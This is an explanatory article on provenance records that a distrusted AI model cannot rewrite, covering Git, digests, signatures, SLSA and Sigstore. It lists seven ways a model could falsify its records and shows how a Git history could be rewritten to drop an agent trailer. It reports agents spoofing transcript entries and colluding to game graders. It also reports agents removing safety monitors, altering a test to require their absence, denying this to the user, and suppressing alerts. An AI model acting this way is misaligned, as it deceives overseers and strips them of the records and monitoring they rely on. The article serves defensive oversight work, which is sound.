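# Tamper-evident provenance records that a distrusted AI model cannot rewrite

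## What are provenance records, and when are they needed?

A provenance record documents who or what made a thing, when, by what process and from which inputs. Museums keep such records for paintings, and software teams keep them for code. In AI research, they cover artifacts, which are anything a project makes and stores, such as code, datasets, evaluation results, proofs and reports. When one artifact is used to make another, their records are linked, and the whole chain behind an artifact is called its lineage.

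People mostly consult these records for routine reasons. Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, mentions finding the root cause of a fault long after someone wrote the code, and finding other faults with the same cause. Both jobs get harder when the suspected cause is an AI model. Suppose a model has spent months helping with research, and its developers then discover that it rigged an evaluation. They stop accepting its statements and past work without checking them, which makes it a distrusted model. Investigators then have to list everything the model made and everything that people or other models built on it, and decide what to redo. They also have to choose a trust cutoff, the moment from which they assume that the model may have acted against them. The model may have been able to edit the records they use for this work.

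### Alignment research by AI agents

AI systems already do some alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model searched for better ways to train a strong model supervised by a weaker one. The copies posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a storage system.

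Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a later, larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a small model with it and sent that model to a separate evaluator for a score. It then posted the result and a snapshot of the code to a forum so that other agents could build on the code. The agents produced 1,601 methods across all runs.

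If Anthropic stopped trusting Opus 4.8, it would have to recheck more than those 1,601 methods. Many could contain code from earlier methods, so clearing one would mean finding out which snapshots went into it. Anthropic would also have to recheck the model's reviews, because a monitor running on Opus 4.8 read and approved each method's code before training, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the transcripts that a later search for cheating had flagged. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, the stronger model. Anthropic's summary of the study describes this as a test of whether Claude could directly align its successors, which Anthropic might later want it to do. The lineage would then run from one model's work into the next model itself.

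In the study, each agent wrote up its method before training, and the system froze the write-up under an immutable identifier before any result came in. Each approval covered one exact version of the code, any edit required a new approval, and the evaluator would not score a method without one. The monitors still found some cheating, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection". Anthropic adds that Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show in its written reasoning, but that this might not hold for future models. If it doesn't, a developer could learn of a problem long after others have built on the work, and would then depend heavily on old records.

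### What today's records contain

Much of this work is stored in Git, the version-control program that most software projects use. Git stores a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit records a set of changes, a message, a date, the names of an author and a committer, and a pointer to the previous commit. Git uses whatever names the user's settings supply, and according to its documentation, a program can override them through environment variables.

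Coding agents record their involvement mainly in trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a commit message. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists the usual forms: an agent adds itself as co-author, less often appears as the author, or adds a line such as "Generated by: Claude". Some agents leave no such record. Many projects now ask contributors for these trailers, though *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) does not settle whether contributors comply. Spinellis wants contributors to record much more, including the model, the prompts and the number of tokens.

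Here is an invented commit that carries an author field, a trailer and a third kind of record, a note about individual lines:

```
commit 7c41e0d
Author: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
Date:   Mon Sep 14 10:12:05 2026

    Add grader for honesty questions

    Co-Authored-By: Claude

Notes (ai):
    grader.py
      session_1 1-40,55-61
      session_2 41-54
```

The note follows the format of Git AI, an open-source Git extension that now belongs to OpenAI, according to a banner on Git AI's *Changelog*. The extension installs hooks, which are small commands that run before and after each coding agent action. After an edit, the hook compares the files with their previous versions and marks the new lines as AI-written. Lines that a person edits between agent actions count as human-written. When someone commits, the tool condenses these marks into a note that maps line ranges to agent sessions. For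 each session, the note also lists the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the full transcript, which is stored outside Git.

The note refers to its commit by the commit's identifier. Some Git operations replace commits with new ones that have different identifiers, so the tool rewrites its notes to match. In its older documentation, Git AI asks people to treat the authorship logs as immutable, but Git does not enforce this convention.

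Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the company behind the Cursor code editor, defines similar records with four types of contributor: human, AI, mixed and unknown. It deliberately does not specify where to store them. Both formats track lines of code, and neither has a dedicated field for other inputs, such as the dataset behind an evaluation result. Researchers who want to trace those inputs have to record them some other way.

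In practice, provenance records are incomplete even where nobody has a motive to falsify them. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof in quantum complexity theory. AI agents generated all 126,367 lines of the proof, but only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) are marked as agent work. The other 1,990 are under human accounts without an agent trailer, because early agent sessions inherited the machine's default Git credentials. Anyone who relied on the author fields would credit most of the project's history to people.

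*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes other gaps in the record of which code an AI wrote. Inline AI suggestions leave no marker, and neither does code that an AI tool writes locally and a person commits. A squash merge, which combines several commits into one, erases the metadata that would have shown the AI's involvement.

Without records, a model's work is hard to recognise by its style. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They removed the agents' marks and trained detectors to tell agent commits from human ones. At best, the detectors ranked a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time. But agents accounted for only 5.9% of the commits, and at that share precision never exceeded 0.332, so about two of every three commits that a detector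 flagged were labelled "human".

In the dataset, "human" only means that nobody found an agent's mark, so some of those labels are probably wrong and true precision may be a bit higher. The larger problem is that the signal came mostly from the length of the commit message and the size of the change (the typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people), and a model could avoid detection by writing shorter messages. Horikawa and colleagues advise agent builders to record attribution at commit time, because later detection cannot recover it.

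### Digests, signatures and tamper evidence

Tying an approval to one exact version of some code requires a name for that exact content, and a digest can serve as the name. A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that anyone can run on any file. SHA-256, a very common hash function, turns a single word or a terabyte of data into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Identical files always have the same digest, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. Finding such a pair by blind search would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, and finding a second file that matches a given one would take around 2²⁵⁶, both far more than any computer could perform.

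Other hash functions are much weaker. The sample record in Cursor's draft identifies a piece of code by a 32-bit value from murmur3, a hash function built for speed. There are only about four billion possible values, so an ordinary laptop can find different text with the same value in minutes. This is fine for tracking code as it moves between files, but it gives no protection against a forger.

Git names each commit by a hash of its contents, which include the message, the author field and the name of the previous commit. Altering a trailer therefore creates a different commit with a new name, and the names of all later commits change too. A Git AI note is stored outside the commit, so editing the note does not change the commit's name.

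A digital signature ties content to the holder of a key. The signer generates two matching keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. The signing procedure takes the private key *sk* and a message *m* and returns a short value, σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key *pk* can then check the signature by computing Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ). The check succeeds if the matching private key produced σ for exactly that message, and it fails if anyone has since changed the message. Without *sk*, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact that names the artifact by its digest, for instance "the model with digest 5e0b… scored 0.81 on this test". The signature shows which key signed the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is true.

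These tools can make records tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected, as with a paper seal across the lid of a jar. A tamper-proof record would be one that nobody could change at all. Research projects usually have to settle for tamper-evident records, because a model that works in a repository needs permission to write there, and an administrator can overwrite almost any file.

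A digest can show that a file has changed, but it cannot restore the original, so investigators also need backups. To detect a change, they need a copy of the digest that was made before the change and kept where the tamperer could not reach it. If the only copy is in the same folder as the file, a model with write access to that folder can replace both, and the new pair will match.

### An invented log of ten records

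A hypothetical research project keeps a log with one record per artifact. A recorder, the component that observes an event and writes its provenance record, adds each new record to the end of the log. An AI model, M, made two of the artifacts, and people made the other eight.

| Record | Artifact | Maker | Inputs | Event after this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dataset: honesty questions | Human | None | |
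| 2 | Code: plotting tool | Human | None | |
| 3 | Code: grader for model answers | M | None | Outside parties countersign the log at size 3 |
| 4 | Report: survey of earlier studies | Human | None | |
| 5 | Code: faster version of the grader | Human | 3 | |
| 6 | Dataset: test prompts | M | None | |
| 7 | Proof: bound on sampling error | Human | None | Outside parties countersign the log at size 7; M then gains logging credentials |
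| 8 | Evaluation result: grader 5 run on prompts 6 | Human | 5, 6 | |
| 9 | Code: backup script | Human | None | |
| 10 | Dataset: French translation of the questions | Human | 1 | |

Records 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 describe human work with no model input. A person ran the evaluation in record 8, but it depends on M's work through both the grader and the test prompts. Record 10 depends only on human work.

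The outside parties countersigned the log when it held three records and again when it held seven. Each time, they signed a checkpoint, which states the log's size and a digest covering every record in it, and kept a copy out of the project's reach. After record 7, M received the credentials for writing to the log, and the last three records were added after that. The repository also contains an eleventh file, a script called filter.py, which has no record in the log.

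### Changed, missing or untrue

Investigators who read this log after losing trust in M need to answer three questions, and a reassuring answer to one does not settle the others.

Digests and signatures can show whether anyone has changed a record since it was written. If someone changes record 3 to list a person as the maker of the grader, the records will no longer match the digest that outsiders signed when there were only three records.

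A log is complete if every event that should have produced a record did. Recomputing digests cannot reveal a record that nobody wrote. The gap around filter.py is visible because the file is still there. If M had run an evaluation and deleted an unfavorable result before any record existed, the repository might contain no trace of the run. Gaps also arise by accident. Git AI lists several coding agents that renamed their editing tools or added new ones, after which its tracker silently missed their edits until an update fixed it.

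A signature doesn't show that a record was true when it was written, because a false statement can be signed too. In the real project of Lu and colleagues, the author field on the 1,990 commits under human accounts can mislead even if nobody alters or deletes any of them. In the invented log, record 10 lists the honesty questions as the only input to the translation, but M already held credentials when that record appeared, so the list may be false. People can write false records too. If the researcher behind record 9 had pasted in a function from a chat with M without mentioning it, that record would be wrong, but all ten records could still pass every digest and signature check.

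## How could a model falsify its own record, and have models tried?

A model could falsify the record of its work in at least seven ways, some of which need much more access than others. The table applies them to the invented log. In that log, M made the grader (record 3) and the test prompts (record 6), and received logging credentials after record 7.

| What M does | Access it needs | Example |
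|---|---|---|
| Erases a record | Permission to delete or overwrite stored records | M deletes record 6, so the log no longer shows who made the test prompts |
| Edits a record | Permission to overwrite stored records | In record 5, M changes the input from "3" to "None", and the faster grader looks like independent human work |
| Backdates a record | Control of the date field, or of the clock behind it | M adds record 9 with a date from before it had credentials |
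| Credits its work to a person or another model | Control of the maker field | M writes the backup script and lists a person as its maker in record 9 |
| Never creates a record | A way to work out of the recorder's sight | M writes filter.py and no record appears |
| Shows different histories to different readers | Control of the server that hands out copies of the log | Investigators download a copy in which a person made the grader, while the outside parties still see the original |
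| Replaces the recorder | Permission to change the logging software or its settings | M's own version of the recorder writes records 8, 9 and 10 |

With an accurate log, investigators could trace four artifacts back to M: the grader, the faster grader that a person built from it, the test prompts, and the evaluation result in record 8. M would need to make more than one change to hide where that result came from. If M only deleted record 6, record 8 would still list it as an input, and the gap in the record numbers would look suspicious. Investigators could also still trace record 8 to M through the two graders. But if M changed the maker to "Human" in both record 3 and record 6, all four artifacts would look like human work, and investigators would have no reason to recheck any of them.

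Those two edits would conflict with the digest that the outside parties signed when the log held seven records. If M named a false maker in record 9 from the start, that would not conflict with anything, because no earlier, truer version of the record ever existed. Detection therefore depends heavily on whether a model changes old records or writes false new ones.

Backdating helps M mainly because of the trust cutoff. If investigators set the cutoff at the moment M received its credentials, they would distrust records 8, 9 and 10 more than the rest. An earlier date on record 9 could move it into the more trusted group. Its position after record 7 would reveal the false date, so M would have to move the record as well as redate it. Loose files in a folder have no fixed order, so investigators may have only the date to go by.

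If M credited its work, such as its test prompts, to a model that everyone still trusts, anyone searching the log for M's name would miss that work.

M can leave a record out without any permissions on the log, as long as it can work somewhere the recorder does not cover. Replacing the recorder takes far more access, but it would let M produce records with plausible dates, makers and inputs that all agree with each other. Even the records about human work would then be unreliable. A model that stole a signing key could get some of the same benefit, since its false records would carry valid signatures.

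### Rewriting history in Git

Anyone with ordinary write access to a Git repository can do several of these things with standard commands. Git computes part of each commit itself, including a digest of the project's files. Whoever makes the commit supplies the names, email addresses, dates and message, and Git does not check whether they are true.

In the invented commit 7c41e0d, this applies to Ana Ruiz's name, the date of 14 September and the trailer that credits Claude. An agent could put her name or a date from last year on its own work without breaking into anything. GitHub, the largest host of Git repositories, links commits to user profiles by email address, so a commit with her address could appear under her account. Lu and colleagues' agents accidentally put human names on their commits.

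Changing an old commit takes a few more steps. Suppose an agent wants to remove the Claude trailer from 7c41e0d, and people have since added two more commits. Since the edit changes the names of all three commits, the agent has to replace each of them with a new one:

```
before:  91d3b7e <- 7c41e0d <- e2f58a4 <- 0b66c19   main
after:   91d3b7e <- d83a90f <- 4c1e7d2 <- f5209be   main
```

The project's files are identical in both versions. The branch name "main" is only a label that points to the newest commit. The agent finishes by moving that label from 0b66c19 to f5209be.

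Every digest in the new history matches its contents, and Git's integrity check passes. The agent computed new digests for the new contents, so it did not have to break the hash function. A researcher who first downloads the repository the next day will get a consistent history that shows no involvement by Claude.

Anyone who kept the old name can easily spot the change. If a colleague wrote down 0b66c19 the week before, she will find that main no longer leads to it. With that one name she can detect a change to any earlier commit, since each name depends on everything before it. Someone with an older copy of the repository would also see a "forced update" notice when fetching the new version. But developers often rewrite recent commits for harmless reasons, such as tidying them up before a merge, so they may ignore the notice.

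Git keeps a local journal, called the reflog, of where each branch used to point. By default it discards entries for abandoned commits after 30 days, and an agent that can write to the machine can delete the journal sooner. Hosting services can protect chosen branches more strongly by refusing forced updates to them. If main is protected this way, the agent would need administrator rights to rewrite it, though it could still put false names and dates into new commits.

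### How agents keep their own logs

For work that never becomes a commit, the main record is often the agent's transcript. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical agent produces one. The model chooses a tool, such as a command or a web search. A program called the agent runtime runs the tool and adds the result to a list of messages, which the model reads before choosing its next step. The transcript therefore contains whatever the tool returned, including false results if someone has interfered with the tool.

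Pirch and colleagues studied four agents: OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, which are similar systems with different approaches to security. All four enforce file restrictions at the same privilege level at which they process input, so anyone who takes control of the code that handles incoming text is already at that level. A conventional operating system separates these jobs. Its core, the kernel, decides which files a program may open, and the program cannot overrule it.

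A log that such an agent stores as an ordinary file would therefore have no better protection than the agent's other files. These agents can also extend themselves by modifying their own code, which could include the code that writes the log.

It is less clear how far this applies to an AI company's research systems. Pirch and colleagues focused mostly on outsiders who attack a user through an agent, and they left out hosted coding assistants, which usually have tighter boundaries. They also argue that well-known operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses they found.

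### Falsified transcripts at OpenAI

The most detailed evidence that models try to falsify records comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent vulnerable software and asked it to obtain a secret string, or flag, by exploiting a specified weakness. Some tasks were impossible. Agents that should have had no contact with each other set up a shared message board, and within hours worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks.

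The agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned in the intended way, so many of them looked for ways to change what the transcripts showed. They seem to have been wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

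OpenAI writes in its own August 2026 report on the incident that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. It adds that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. OpenAI also found little evidence that the models tried to thwart human reviewers.

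METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out a separate review. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Almost all the material came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI chose the period and supplied the data, and it could redact non-public information from the published report.

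At least 20% of the agents in these transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. METR thinks this is probably an underestimate, and earlier counts with looser criteria came to around 50%. Some agents developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false entries of this kind. In one of them, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" instead, and there was no pause.

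The only false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one, and the agents' preparation for the deception remained visible in their transcripts. However, METR could not rule out larger falsifications that were harder to notice. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the work to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for false entries but missed some that the investigators knew about. METR thinks this was mostly because the tampering was complex and ran in the background. Still, it is awkward that GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in his short summary of the joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

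The agents had less success altering the record of what they had already done. Many had seen a flag they were not supposed to have, and they aimed to remove this from their transcripts. Some edited or deleted the logs they could reach inside their own test environments, but OpenAI's transcripts did not come from those logs. The agents realised this, and one noted in its reasoning that such a log was "Not source of truth", but some still tried to change the record this way.

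METR saw no agent succeed in changing the earlier parts of a real transcript by 13 July. A successful deletion might have left no evidence, but the investigators were fairly confident that none had occurred because the agents had failed at it so often. The investigators were less sure about the following days, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

The finding that 7% of transcripts contained false entries appears to conflict with OpenAI's statement that tampering never affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR published without having seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. Perhaps OpenAI meant that no agent changed an entry after OpenAI's systems had stored it, which would fit METR's findings. OpenAI's statement may also rest on different data, since it examined millions of training and evaluation runs.

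Even under the more favourable reading, a false output that reaches the log is a serious problem for investigators. A digest of the transcript containing "SPOOFTEST" would still match today, even though the command's output is false.

OpenAI also describes a case of backdating, though this time the task called for it and the agent was not hiding anything. During training, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. The training process rewarded the result. The case shows that a stored date can prove little when the writer controls the machine.

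The conditions at OpenAI were unusual because it had asked the models to hack, given them some tasks with no solution, and switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure in these tests and found that ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. That experiment did not measure tampering with records, so the effect on tampering is unknown.

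### Attempts to mislead people

When the agents at OpenAI wrote reasoning about transcripts, they always wrote about the automated scorer. Greenblatt reports that a search for attempts to deceive people found few, and that one typical of the worst was a malicious code change with a misleading description. An agent at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went further in the same month.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a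 new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

In terms of the seven threats, the agent edited old records and credited its work to people who did not exist. The edits were aimed at human readers and hid little from AISI, which had the transcripts of the runs on its own systems. AISI found no agent that tried to attack those systems. It warns that it saw only a few such events under very specific conditions, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. It also cannot tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

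Two cases from October 2026 involved agents doing ordinary engineering work inside OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes the models as already available to the public. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* gives the fuller account.

An employee asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to move a program to a new setup by copying an existing example. Another agent had already told the Astra agent never to disable the program's safety monitor. When the Astra agent passed the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents then took the weaker wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. The Astra agent reported that the work was complete but did not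 mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it claimed it had not.

In this case the agent removed a monitor and then gave a false account of its own work. The false account was fairly easy to refute by comparing the new code with the old. The loss of the monitor was harder to make up for, because it recorded nothing the program did while it was gone. Changing the test made things worse, because the test would then have failed if someone had restored the monitor.

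In the other October case, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol had been told not to post messages in Slack, the company's chat system. After some hesitation, it applied the instruction to safety alerts as well and suppressed them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has also seen several agents launch new programs with monitoring turned off, so OpenAI could observe the agents but not the programs they had started.

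The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has no "satisfying explanation" yet for why the agents did this. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it. In both incidents, the agents considered whether to keep the safeguard and found a reason in their instructions to drop it. This looks more like careless reading than a plan to escape scrutiny, but carelessness does not explain why the Astra agent denied it afterwards.

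### Missing traces without a clear motive

Records can also disappear in ways that leave the motive unclear. On 1 October 2026, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security published *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), about OpenAI agents that searched government and other websites for data between March and September. Their task was apparently to collect public statistics, and they used outside services when they could not get the data directly. The firm reports that some of these methods left records erased or inaccessible, so it could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

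The agents had opened private accounts on a website-scanning service, which concealed their searches, and had created temporary email inboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours. Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents were deliberately covering their tracks, according to the Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, although the headline suggests they were. Yeni Safak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* gives the other explanation, that restrictions in the test pushed the agents towards these services. An agent that cannot open a website directly has a practical reason to use a scanning service, and it needs an email address to register.

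Asymmetric's team worked for 48 hours using only public data. Transluce, an independent research lab, had the same problem a week earlier. It called its public evidence incomplete and could not rule out successful attempts through private scans, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026). OpenAI's internal logs might fill some of these gaps. Outside investigators face the same gaps whether or not the agents meant to hide their searches.

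### From test scores to research lineage

None of these cases involved a record of research lineage, such as which dataset an evaluation used or which model wrote a piece of code. Most of the attempts to tamper with transcripts aimed to fool an automated grader during a single run. An agent optimizing only for a good score gains little by changing a lineage record that people might consult six months later.

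A model would gain more from falsifying its record if the record affected its score. Chen and colleagues' evaluator, for instance, scored only approved code. That rule is sensible, but it gives an agent trying to get a score a reason to forge an approval. Any project that pays for, publishes or rewards only work with a clean provenance record would create the same incentive.

An agent could also mislead investigators without intending to. Suppose M had faked a test's output to satisfy an automated check while working on the faster grader in record 5, and a person had relied on that output, finished the grader and used it for the evaluation in record 8. The recorder would correctly list the grader as an input, and nobody would have altered the log. Investigators later checking whether the grader worked would find a passing test in the transcript and nothing in the log to suggest that the test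 never ran.

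## What does a signature on a model's output prove?

A valid signature on a model's output proves that someone used a particular key to sign those exact bytes. Whether it also supports other claims, such as that the maker named in the record made the file or that the date is right, depends on who could use the key. If the model could have used it, a signed record of the model's work is little more reliable than an unsigned claim from the model.

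### Signing record 3

Record 3 of the invented log lists M as the maker of the grader. To sign the record, the recorder computes the SHA-256 digest of the grader's file and writes a statement that identifies the file by that digest and gives its maker, inputs and date. The recorder then signs the statement with a private key and stores the signature alongside it.

A common format for such statements comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording how people produce software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four main fields, which could look like this for record 3:

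```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "answer_grader.py",
      "digest": { "sha256": "c81f09d2..." }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "research record, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "record": 3,
    "maker": "M",
    "process": "agent session 12",
    "inputs": [],
    "time": "2026-09-02T14:20:00Z"
  }
}
```

The example shortens the digest, and real statements have web addresses in the two type fields. The subject is the artifact, and the predicate holds the claims about it. Anyone can define a new type of predicate, so this one's fields follow the columns of the invented log. Software builds have a standard predicate with fields for the build's parameters, its dependencies and the platform that ran it, but VirtusLab's *6.7.6 Build Provenance and Attestations* notes that "populating a field does not prove its value".

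Suppose a researcher wants to use the grader a month later. She computes the digest of her copy and compares it with the one in the statement. She then checks the signature with the recorder's public key. She must get that key from outside the record, because a forger could enclose a key of their own. She also needs rules for which keys she accepts for which claims, and for whether she will use work by M at all.

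The digests would differ if M had changed a line of the grader in the meantime, and the signature check would fail if M had changed the maker to "Human".

The choice of hash function matters too. An in-toto statement can list digests from several hash functions, and a file needs to match only one that both sides accept. With SHA-1, an older function, people can now make two different files with the same digest. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a specification for securing software builds, describes how an attacker could get a harmless file reviewed and then submit a malicious one with the same SHA-1 digest. If the researcher accepted SHA-1, M could swap the grader this way even if the statement also listed a SHA-256 digest.

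### Who can use the key?

A false statement signed with the right key would pass every one of the researcher's checks. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which presents a system for signing records of AI agent runs, openly acknowledges this limit. The system detected all three kinds of tampering in the paper's tests, but no later check will detect a false record signed by someone who holds the key.

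The simplest arrangement is to give M the key, perhaps as a file in the container where it works. M could then sign a version of record 9 that names a person as the maker or carries last year's date. The signature would still rule out forgery by anyone without the key, which is useful while people trust M, but it wouldn't protect investigators against M. M could also copy the key and keep signing from another machine after the project shuts down its container.

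A project could instead keep the key in a separate signing service, which signs statements that M submits without ever showing M the key. Administrators can cut off M's access at once, and the service can keep a list of everything it has signed. But if the service signs whatever M submits, M can get the same false record signed while it still has access. The service could add facts it can check itself, such as "M submitted this claim at 14:20", which can be true even when the claim is false.

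In the strongest arrangement, the serving platform, which runs M and passes on its output, writes and signs the statement. The statement records what the platform observed: which model ran, the digests of the prompt and the output, and the time. If M's output included the comment "written by Ana Ruiz", the comment would be part of the signed output, but the maker field would still name M.

Even then, a platform's signature can only attest to what the platform observed. When an agent runs a command, the serving platform receives the request, but the result comes from the machine that ran the command. This arrangement would have given valid signatures to the false command outputs that METR found in OpenAI's transcripts. Seyedkazemi Ardebili mentions a proposal called *Notarized Agents*, in which the services that an agent calls sign receipts for the calls they observe. Receipts would help with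 calls to outside services, but no outside service could sign one for a command that runs entirely inside M's container.

In the larger version of NovaFabric, the agent's machine sends a digest of each event to a separate collector, which signs the events in batches. The paper gives speed as the reason, since signing each event immediately would slow the agent down. The design also keeps the signing key off the agent's machine, but the collector still relies on software there to report events faithfully. An agent that altered this software could get false events signed without access to the key.

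### SLSA and the untrusted build

Software companies faced a similar problem before AI agents did. They wanted proof of which source code went into a finished program, even if someone had tampered with the process that built it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification for this. It separates the tenant, an untrusted user who decides which steps a build runs, from the control plane, the part of the build platform that starts builds and produces their provenance. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

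| Level | Main requirement | What it takes to forge provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There may be no provenance to forge |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | Builds cannot influence each other, and user-defined build steps cannot reach the signing key | A vulnerability that most adversaries could not exploit |

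Level 2 is meant partly to deter people who face legal or financial consequences, such as employees who could lose their jobs. This deterrent works poorly on M, which has no job to lose. A project that wants signatures to remain reliable even if M is no longer trusted should therefore aim for something like Level 3.

M fits the role of SLSA's tenant fairly well, although SLSA was not designed for model outputs. The commands and code that M runs are the build steps, and M's container is the build environment. The system that starts and records M's sessions is the control plane.

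Level 3 would require that M's container have no access to the signing key, whether in a file, a setting or the memory of another process. The control plane would have to generate or verify nearly every field of the provenance. M would also have to be unable to leave altered tools behind for a later session or put false entries into a cache that other sessions use. A good way to test a setup is to assume M controls everything inside its container and ask whether it could still get a false record signed.

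An attack on 11 May 2026 shows why these rules go beyond hiding the key. Attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and the files carried valid provenance attestations. According to SLSA (2026), the attack had three steps:

1. The attackers proposed a code change, and a misconfigured workflow ran their code with the project's own permissions.
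2. This code placed altered files in a cache, and the project's release workflow later loaded them.
3. The altered files searched the release workflow's memory for the token that proved its identity, then used the token to sign and publish the packages.

The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and build platform, so checking for the expected builder would not have helped. The most obvious warning was that packages had appeared during two release runs that both ended in failure.

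Some reports described the attestations as Level 3, but according to SLSA's account, the built-in provenance of npm, the registry that distributed the packages, is Level 2. By the same account, a true Level 3 platform would have blocked the attack, because one build could not have poisoned another's cache or reached the signing identity. SLSA's maintainers have an interest in that conclusion, but it follows fairly directly from the three steps. A coding agent could be well placed for a similar attack, since it routinely proposes code changes and runs builds.

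### What Level 3 leaves out

Level 3 has gaps that matter more for research lineage than for publishing software. It requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, so record 8 in the invented log could meet Level 3 and still leave out the test prompts that M made. An artifact's level also doesn't depend on the levels of its inputs. The faster grader in record 5 could have excellent provenance even if nobody had signed anything about M's original.

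The SLSA specification also lets build steps report the digests of their own outputs. It argues that a false digest is harmless because any build could have produced a given file by copying it. Someone checking a software package cares whether it came from the right source.

For model outputs, copying is a bigger concern. Suppose M writes a script and asks T, a model that everyone still trusts, to repeat it word for word. The platform could truthfully sign a statement that T produced the script. If the statement covers only T's output, the script will look like T's own work. Investigators can find M's script in T's prompt if the statement also includes the prompt's digest and someone has kept the prompt itself.

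People who control the platform can also undermine its records. On GitHub, for example, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. They then depend on whoever can edit the shared workflow, so M must not be able to edit it.

### Certificates that last ten minutes

Long-lived signing keys are attractive to steal. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents obtained a service's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials, which the service accepted.

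Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids storing such keys. Its client creates a new key pair in memory for each signature. The user or program proves its identity with a token from a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page, the certificate is valid for 10 minutes. The client signs the artifact and stores the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. After that, it no longer needs the private key.

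The identity can belong to a workload (a particular running program) instead of a person. A research platform could give M's sessions an identity such as "agent sessions, honesty project". M could then get a certificate in Ana Ruiz's name only if it first obtained a token for her account.

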